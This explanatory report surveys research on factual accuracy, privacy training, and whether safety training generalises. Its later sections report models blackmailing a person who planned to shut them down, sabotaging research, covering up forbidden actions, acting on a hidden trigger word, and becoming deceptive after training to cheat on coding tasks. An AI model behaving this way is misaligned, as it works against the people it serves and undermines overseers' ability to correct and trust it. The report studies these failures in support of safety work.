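*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) is an independent benchmark of factual questions from several professional fields. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty rule at $t=0.5$. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

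Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its index of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and gives no full answer to the other 9%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, got 67% right and had an index of 43 in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, which implies 24% wrong and again 9% without a full answer. The error rate has halved, apparently because the newer model has more knowledge, not because it abstains more often. When Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

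The benchmark also ranks models by hallucination rate, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate at its medium setting. In the earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%, so a model can have a low rate even if it knows very little.

Developers still trade wrong answers against abstentions from one model version to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

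## How are models trained to follow privacy guidelines, and what undoes that training?

Developers write rules for how a model should handle personal information, then turn them into example answers, preference pairs or rewards. In most experiments with small open models, this training cut improper disclosures by a third to a half. The models still leaked often, and some left out facts that the recipient needed. Further fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can undo a model's privacy behaviour without changing its scores on ordinary safety tests.

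### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under its privacy rule, they should not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. For public figures, they should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, the model should therefore give the office number but not the personal one.

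OpenAI's rules also prohibit needless refusals, such as refusing to give a mayor's office number or to list estate agents in a Texas town. If a user who wants a business partnership asks for the home addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company, the model should withhold the private details and suggest another way to make contact, rather than just refusing or giving a plan for collecting the data. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names and phone numbers, the model should make the table, because the user already has the information.

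OpenAI has since revised the document, and the October 2026 version has new guidance on context, memory and personalization, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's notices. Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. Claude's constitution lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that the model should weigh against one another.

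Most of OpenAI's examples involve a user asking for someone's details. An assistant with access to a person's email, calendar and files could include private facts from them in any message it writes, even when nobody asks for any, so it has to determine which facts belong there.

### Contextual integrity

Researchers can describe that judgement using contextual integrity, a 2004 theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. A flow has five parts: a sender, a recipient, a subject (the person the information is about), a type of information, and the terms of sharing (the "transmission principle").

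Suppose Ana has epilepsy, and her AI assistant writes two messages for her.

| | Message to her neurologist | Message to her manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana, through her assistant | Ana, through her assistant |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Information | She has epilepsy | She has epilepsy |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her employer |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | To get Thursday afternoon off |
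| Appropriate? | Yes | No |

The manager needs to know when Ana will be away and perhaps that she has a medical appointment, but not that she has epilepsy. If Ana asks the assistant to tell her manager about the epilepsy so that colleagues know what to do during a seizure, the assistant may do so, because she has agreed to share it for that purpose. A filter that blocks the word "epilepsy" would get two of these three cases wrong.

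Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, turn the test into a formula. In simpler notation, it is

$$m \text{ complies} \iff \text{for every } f\in m \text{ there is a } p\in P \text{ with } p(f)=1$$

Here $m$ is a message and $f$ is one of the flows in it, with a subject, sender, recipient and information. $P$ is the set of transmission principles that apply in the context, and $p(f)$ is 1 if principle $p$ permits the flow. The message complies if each flow is permitted by at least one principle. A message that gives Ana's manager both the time of her absence and her diagnosis contains two flows. The norm that employees tell their managers about absences permits the first, but nothing permits the second, so the message does not comply.

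The principles in $P$ are hard to write down. Some are laws, but most are unwritten expectations that differ between people and cultures and change over time.

### From a written rule to a training signal

A developer could train a model on this rule with SFT by having it imitate a message that asks for Thursday afternoon off for a medical appointment. For preference training, the developer could pair that message with one that names the diagnosis and mark the first as better. The examples in OpenAI's document would suit preference training because they set compliant answers beside violations. For reinforcement learning, the developer could score the model's messages with a program, or with a judge model that has the written rule in its instructions, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI.

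All three methods need examples where disclosure is right and examples where it is wrong. If every good answer in the training data leaves out a person's diagnosis, the model may learn to leave it out of a message to that person's neurologist too.

Two benchmarks are common in this research. PrivacyLens has 493 scenarios based on privacy regulations, crowdsourced norms and earlier research. The model receives a record of what an assistant has already done, such as searching emails, and has to take the last step. In one scenario, a bank manager asks for some insights on savings to send to his son for a school project, and the manager's notes contain a named customer's balance of more than $500,000. CIMemories tests long-term memory using fictional user profiles with about 100 facts each. Labels mark which facts a task needs and which would be inappropriate, so for a loan application, income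 is marked as needed and medical history as inappropriate.

### A reward for sharing the right facts

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used very little data to train models to distinguish facts a task requires from facts that should stay private. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes how GPT-4 wrote all 729 examples. For each one, GPT-4 started from a type of message, an area of life (one of ten, such as healthcare or work) and one of three principles: confidentiality, sharing no more than the task requires, or consent. It then wrote a task, a list of facts the task required and a list of facts that should stay private, and mixed both lists into a conversation without labels.

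The researchers trained on 590 of these examples with GRPO. The prompt told the model to consider each personal fact first, decide whether sharing it was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, and then write the message. The reward counts keywords:

$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|}-\frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

$A$ is the set of required keywords, $D$ is the set of restricted ones, and the subscript marks those that appear in the message. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

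Suppose the required keywords for Ana's message to her manager are "Thursday" and "2 pm", and the restricted ones are "epilepsy" and the name of her medicine. A message with both required keywords and no restricted ones scores 1. An empty message scores 0, as does one with all four keywords. A message with both required keywords and "epilepsy", but not the medicine's name, scores 0.5.

If the model writes these four messages as a group, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.41. The clean message has an advantage of +1.5. The message that mentions epilepsy has an advantage of +0.3 because the other two are worse, so training makes it slightly *more* probable. Early in training, the method can therefore reinforce a partial leak.

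On held-out examples of the same kind, the share of messages that contained every required keyword and no restricted ones rose from 29.7% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B. PrivacyLens is a harder test because its scenarios are longer and involve tool use. The table shows results from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*. "Prompt" means the model received the instruction to reason about each fact but no training. A judge model scored helpfulness from 0 to 3.

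| Model | Leakage, original | Leakage, prompt | Leakage, trained | Helpfulness, original | Helpfulness, prompt | Helpfulness, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

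Training cut leakage by about a third in three of the four models and left them about as helpful as before. Mistral leaked slightly less with the prompt alone, but its answers became much less useful. Llama's leakage didn't fall, but its rate was probably low in large part because it rarely completed the task. Lan reports that leakage among only Llama's helpful answers fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

A reward based on keywords is crude, since a message that says Ana "has seizures" contains neither restricted keyword and would earn full marks. The benchmark also seems to understate the risk in real use. When Microsoft turned PrivacyLens scenarios into live tasks with working email and note-taking tools, leakage by OpenAI's o3 rose from 17.4% to 24.3%, even though the model had instructions to be discreet. PrivacyChecker, a set of added instructions that make a model list and judge each flow of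 information before acting, reduced leakage in the live tasks to 6.7% without any training.

### Training on legal cases

Developers can take norms from existing laws instead of inventing them. Hu and colleagues used 6,348 cases under three laws: the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), HIPAA (the US law on medical records) and the EU AI Act. For each case, the model decides whether the law permits the conduct, prohibits it or does not apply.

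They started from OpenThinker-7B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had DeepSeek-R1 generate reasoning for the training cases and kept the responses that passed a check. They used about 5,000 of these for SFT, then trained the model with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
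| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% | 70.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 87.3% | 81.4% | 70.5% | 79.7% |
| After SFT | 91.7% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| After SFT and PPO | 92.2% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 88.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.64 points is the difference between the last row and the first. About half of that gain came before any legal training, and SFT accounted for most of the rest. PPO added 0.93 points. Judging by the percentages, there were only 43 HIPAA test cases, so PPO's improvement there is a single case, which accounts for most of its effect on the average. The largest gains were on the AI Act, which is mainly about how people use AI systems. On the GDPR, the original Qwen model was already right 88% of the time.

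PPO helped more on a second test, in which the model had to identify details of a case, such as the sender. Accuracy was 72.2% for the original Qwen model, 71.8% after SFT and 75.3% after PPO. Neither test checks what the model discloses when it writes a message itself, so a model that classifies a case correctly could still include a diagnosis in an email.

### Leaving out too much

Most privacy norms aren't laws, so the best evidence about them is what people think. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, had 599 people judge the actions of AI agents in 1,350 invented scenarios. Each scenario came with two possible messages or posts, and the annotators marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed. They also marked which one they preferred and explained their choices. Two annotators agreed on whether something was a leak 78% of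 the time, so even a perfectly trained model would often act in ways that some people disagree with.

The researchers turned these judgements into rewards in two ways. First, they trained a reward model on the preferences and the leak labels. Second, they gave a judge model the annotators' comments on the two original responses and had it compare pairs of new responses to the same scenario on a scale from −2 to +2. The reward for each new response was its average margin over the others in its group. The judge started as a copy of the model being trained, so the trained model couldn't improve just by imitating a stronger one.

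A model can avoid every leak by writing almost nothing. To prevent this, Tamber and colleagues set a minimum length of half the average length of the two original responses and subtracted up to 4 points from any shorter response. The table shows results on 200 held-out scenarios, including those for a model trained with Lan and colleagues' keyword reward and data. The same response can leak some information and omit other information.

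| Model | Leaks | Omits needed facts | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| With keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| With trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| With judge and human comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

The keyword reward and the trained reward model reduced leaks partly by making the model withhold more. The reward model probably had this effect because it was not trained on omissions. Annotators had marked too few of them, so the researchers left those labels out. In Nemotron, the judge with human comments halved leaks without making the model withhold more. In Qwen3-8B, the judge reduced leaks from 75% to 41%, but omissions rose from 41% to 49%.

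Telling a model to protect privacy can also increase omissions. With such an instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 22.8% of scenarios instead of 34.1%, but its omissions rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.5% and omitted slightly less than without the instruction, but it was also one of the two judges in these tests, so it helped grade its own responses. All these rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, because the tests included only scenarios in which models had already leaked. Both commercial models now have successors.

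### How helpful data undoes privacy

Companies often fine-tune a finished model again for their own purposes. *Privacy Collapse*, a study from January 2026, tested how this affects contextual privacy in six models, five from OpenAI and one from Meta.

The main experiment used 3,000 invented requests to an office assistant, each with two answers. In the proactive answer, the assistant decides which emails, files or logs to use, while in the control answer it asks the user before using them. In one example, a user asks to be reminded of their last appointment, and both answers give the doctor, date and time. In the control answer, the assistant then offers more help with the appointment, while in the proactive one it mentions that the user had been discussing back pain and offers articles about it.

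The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train one copy of each model on the proactive answers and another on the control answers. They then tested the copies on PrivacyLens, whose scenarios have little to do with office assistance.

| Model | Original | After proactive data | After control data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
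| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

The study reports that accuracy fell by a relative average of 70.2% with the proactive data and less than 1.5% with the control data. The control figure doesn't match the individual results, in which three models lost between 14% and 17% of their accuracy and the average loss is about 7.5%. Fine-tuning on cautious answers therefore did some harm, but the proactive answers did far more in every model.

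The size of the fall partly reflects the test. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it was acceptable to include the information, rather than writing a message themselves, and the right answer was "No". Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o mini's 1.6% means it answered "Yes" almost every time. It may have become worse at judging privacy, or it may have learned to approve whatever an assistant proposes to do. Li and colleagues' stereotype test had the same weakness.

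CIMemories is better evidence of what the models would disclose, because it had them write whole messages. Accuracy fell by 15% on average, a much smaller but still clear loss. In one example, the user's stored memories include a divorce, therapy sessions and the suspension of a professional licence, and the task is to ask a team leader for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 gave two general reasons, a changed work schedule and professional development, while the fine-tuned version mentioned "the licensing situation". About three-quarters of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's leaks on this benchmark involved stored personal identifiers that the task didn't need, most often a home address. The rest gave too much medical or legal detail to people who had a reason to receive the message.

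The proactive data may also not have been entirely benign. GPT-4o mini wrote it under instructions to give answers that seem helpful but cross boundaries, to present the intrusion as personalization or efficiency, and to name the norm that each answer violated. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful conversations might have a smaller effect.

### Sympathy, customer service and mathematics

To check this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 examples from each of several existing datasets. EmpatheticDialogues contains conversations about emotional situations, TweetSumm real customer-support exchanges, and GSM8K school mathematics problems. They also modified a set of programming answers by adding statements that print the program's internal variables, as programmers do when debugging. The table shows the relative fall in PrivacyLens accuracy.

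| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| EmpatheticDialogues with users' demographic details | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| EmpatheticDialogues with demographic and financial details | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| TweetSumm | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

The mathematics problems caused no measurable loss, so fine-tuning itself isn't the cause. These falls are much smaller than those from the proactive data, but companies really do use conversations of this kind. Adding irrelevant personal details made the loss worse, even though the assistant in the training data never misused them. The code result is the strangest, and the researchers suspect that the model learned to treat any information it can access as something to display. They did not report a run on the same code without the print statements, so ordinary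 code might have a similar effect.

A company could easily miss the damage. After training on the empathy and support data, the models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, changed by at most 2%, and their scores on a common-sense test stayed the same or improved. Someone could also hide the problem on purpose. When the researchers trained models to be proactive only after a trigger word, the models handled privacy normally without the word and leaked more with it.

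### Where the change happens inside the model

The study also examined the layers of Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning on the proactive data. One method, the logit lens, converts a layer's internal state into next-token probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. In the original model, the early layers showed no preference between sharing and withholding, and a strong preference for withholding appeared only near the end. The fine-tuned model showed almost no preference through most of its layers, and its last layers favoured sharing.

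The second method represents the distinction between private and leaky responses as a direction in the model's internal states:

$$v^{\ell}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}}\big[h^{\ell}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{leaky}}}\big[h^{\ell}(x)\big]$$

Here $h^{\ell}(x)$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ for response $x$, and the two averages are over responses that protect private information and responses that leak it. If fine-tuning doesn't change this distinction, $v^{\ell}$ points the same way before and after, giving a cosine similarity of 1. The similarity stayed high in every layer for common-sense questions, but for privacy it dropped sharply from about layer 25 of 32 and reached −0.75 in the last layer, so the direction had nearly reversed.

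Evidence from one model and 50 scenarios suggests that the features behind privacy decisions are in the late layers and are easier to disturb than those for common sense. Late layers are also where a model selects its next word, so some of the reversal may only reflect the output word switching from "No" to "Yes".

The researchers also used this direction to find harmful training examples. They scored each example by the dot product of its internal state with $v^{\ell}$, so a negative score means the example pushes the model away from protecting privacy. Conversations in which users described their feelings and the assistant sympathised scored lowest, while brisk, practical exchanges scored higher. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of EmpatheticDialogues reduced the loss from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

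Mixing in cautious examples helped less. GPT-4o mini lost 65% of its accuracy when half of the training data was proactive and half was control data, compared with 98% when all of it was proactive. Showing a model up to 256 proactive examples in its prompt, without any training, had no significant effect, so the damage seems to require a change to the parameters.

### Personal data in the fine-tuning set

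Fine-tuning can also put private facts into a model. Gekhman and colleagues' model eventually memorised all the unfamiliar facts in its training data. Those facts were about places and companies, but a model fine-tuned in the same way on a hospital's patient records could output diagnoses. Stopping the training early and removing names both help, although a rare illness and a small town may be enough to identify someone.

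Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. A randomised training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as one in 100,000. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including Ana's record makes any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from that allowance, so someone who studies the model can learn almost nothing about whether her record was in the data. With $\varepsilon=8$, the limit rises to almost 3,000 times as likely, so the formal guarantee is weak.

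At each training step, the usual method computes a separate gradient for every example, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length limit, adds the gradients together and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. The limit prevents any single record from changing the model much, and the noise hides the influence each record still has.

Differentially private fine-tuning needs more computation and memory than ordinary fine-tuning, and it usually reduces accuracy. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) reports results for RoBERTa-Large on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The model scored 90.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.8% after private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon=6.7$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. The model loses the most accuracy on facts that appear in only one record, because the method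 is meant to hide them.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If it covers single documents and Ana appears in 50 of them, her $\varepsilon$ can be up to 50 times as large. The guarantee applies only to the data used in that round of training. If Ana's assistant finds her diagnosis in her inbox, differential privacy doesn't stop it from including the diagnosis in the message to her manager.

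## Does safety training carry over to new situations?

Safety training carries over to only some new situations, and their superficial resemblance to the training data is a poor guide to which ones. In one set of experiments at Anthropic, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas improved its behaviour in dilemmas it faced itself. Training it on cases much like the test improved its test score but not its results on broader audits. Bad behaviour can also carry over, as when models trained only to write insecure code recommended violence in conversations unrelated to code.

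### How developers train safety behaviour

For SFT, developers collect demonstrations of refusing and of helping safely. If a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, the assistant in a good demonstration declines and offers to talk about the distrust behind the request. The data should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program, paired with helpful answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that contains an alarming word.

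Harmlessness preferences come from comparisons like those of Bai and colleagues, in which crowdworkers marked the more harmful of two answers. The reward model then learns to score the less harmful answer higher.

Developers can also turn written safety rules into a rubric for a judge model. A simple reward of this kind is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is a helpfulness score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $c_k$ is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the answer meets criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Suppose full instructions for reading the partner's messages score 2 for helpfulness and any refusal scores 0.5. If "declines" has a weight of 2 and "lectures the user" a weight of −0.3, a polite refusal gets a total of 2.5, a refusal that lectures the user gets 2.2 and the instructions get 2. For a harmless request, "declines" would need a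 negative weight.

A newer approach is to train the model on documents that explain the rules, such as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, the document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Anthropic also has models write articles, podcast transcripts and stories consistent with the constitution, then trains on them as if they were pretraining text, which it calls synthetic document fine-tuning.

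### Refusing to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant that reads a company's email learns that someone plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the person.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. They tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on three "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

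The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios that closely resembled the test, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Training on these had little effect. The researchers then produced new answers with extra instructions in the system message, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. In these answers the assistant still behaved well, and it explained its ethical reasons more often.

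The last dataset, "difficult advice", put the user rather than the AI in the dilemma. In one transcript, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defences affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and discusses how to respond faster while people keep control of the serious decisions.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
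|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the data. It also gave the best overall score on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Such training is risky because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first Claude model trained with the newer methods.

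The advice data were not wholly independent of the honeypots, because Claude wrote the prompts after reading a summary of the behaviour Anthropic was worried about, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The honeypots differed from the advice data in format but posed a closely related moral problem.

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail happened mainly because almost all of Claude 4's safety data were chats without tools, so in a story about an AI agent the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In a test of research sabotage, Claude misbehaved much more when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

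### Training on documents and stories

If pretraining left the model with bad expectations about AIs, training it on more pretraining-style text might change them. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The model also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form.

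The benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round used only environments designed to make the model harmless, which would tend to reinforce the earlier training. The result is weak evidence of whether the benefit would last through extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding.

OpenAI had less success with a similar method. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs before its final fine-tuning. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made no substantial difference. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so either the content of Anthropic's documents or the kind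 of training that followed could explain the different results.

Anthropic's own researchers are also cautious. In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had achieved a perfect score of 0% on the blackmail tests a year earlier, but this did not guarantee that later models would behave well in other situations.

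### When bad examples spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. When asked about unrelated topics, the model sometimes said that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked to show the effect, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

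*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice. The team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests was affected about as much, so the effect isn't simply a loss of refusals.

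When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it also became misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training draws on an idea of misbehaviour the model already has.

Insecure code doesn't have this effect on most open models, though. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and copies of them on secure code for comparison. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average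 score was after training on insecure code, in two runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

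The other seven models showed no significant effect. Larger models tended to be affected more, but this correlation depends on a few very large models. Small models can become misaligned too. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models, and other researchers have found misalignment rates of 40% in a model with only 14 billion parameters.

Models trained on insecure code usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This did not work for models trained on harmful medical advice, which became misaligned early in training. But advice that endangers patients is close in subject to test questions about harm and safety, so some of that early misalignment may be the model doing what it was trained to do.

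*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. Its benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It also measures coherence and general ability, since a model that fine-tuning has damaged may give harmful answers because it has become less coherent or capable. Across eight open models and 13 training datasets, two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no misalignment, so the misalignment came from the bad answers rather than the prompts.

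### Why it spreads

The best-supported explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. A model trained on fiction and internet arguments has learned to write like villains and trolls. If training rewards bad advice, making such a character more active lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into a large number of separate features. They compared features before and after fine-tuning, then tested the ones that had grown most by changing the internal state directly:

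$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the internal state at one layer, $v$ is the direction that represents the feature, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. One feature was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Some of the reasoning models named a character, such as a "bad boy persona", in their chains of thought.

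In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

But the character account is incomplete. Models trained on different bad data misbehave in different ways, and no single feature that Wang and colleagues found matched any one model's whole pattern of misbehavior. A model they trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on their main test, but it became more deceptive and its villain feature was more active.

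Other researchers emphasise the intention that the training data imply. One remedy, inoculation prompting, rewrites the training prompts to request the bad behaviour. The bad answer then counts as following instructions and implies less about the assistant's character. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, inoculation prompting cut misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could still bring much of it back. Other explanations concern the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

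### Losing refusals through harmless training

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety when the training data are harmless. Developers often adapt a finished model to a task such as summarising or coding, and several studies have found that the model then refuses fewer harmful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein cite one in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5%, and in their own experiments even training on secure code weakened safety somewhat. *Privacy Collapse* describes a related case, the loss of contextual privacy after training on helpful conversations.

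An obvious protection is to mix safety examples into the new training data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed this mathematically. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safety}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the example answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the safety examples. They prove that the loss of safety shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$, but only down to a floor that depends on how far the safety examples differ from those in the model's original safety training. This matters because most developers never publish their original data, so anyone who adapts the model has to use a substitute.

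The cost to the task, $G_f$, is how far the model's loss on the task data exceeds the lowest possible loss. It has an upper limit:

$$G_f\;\le\;\lambda\sum_{x\in\text{both}}\hat{D}(x)\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big]$$

The sum covers prompts that occur in both datasets. $\hat{D}(x)$ is prompt $x$'s share of the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the safety answers $\hat\mu(x)$ differ from the task answers $\mu_f(x)$. If a tenth of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, the divergence on each is 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, then the limit is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. On average, the model then gives the task's answers at most about 10% less probability than it could have. If no prompts overlap, the limit is zero, and safety training doesn't lower the probability of the task's answers.

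That last result is too optimistic for real models because it assumes that one set of parameters can fit both kinds of answer perfectly, so that prompts conflict only if they are the same. Real models use the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one prompt can change the answer to another. For example, learning about Bergadena could change a model's answer about Milan. This may be why training on data with no dangerous requests can make a model refuse fewer of them.

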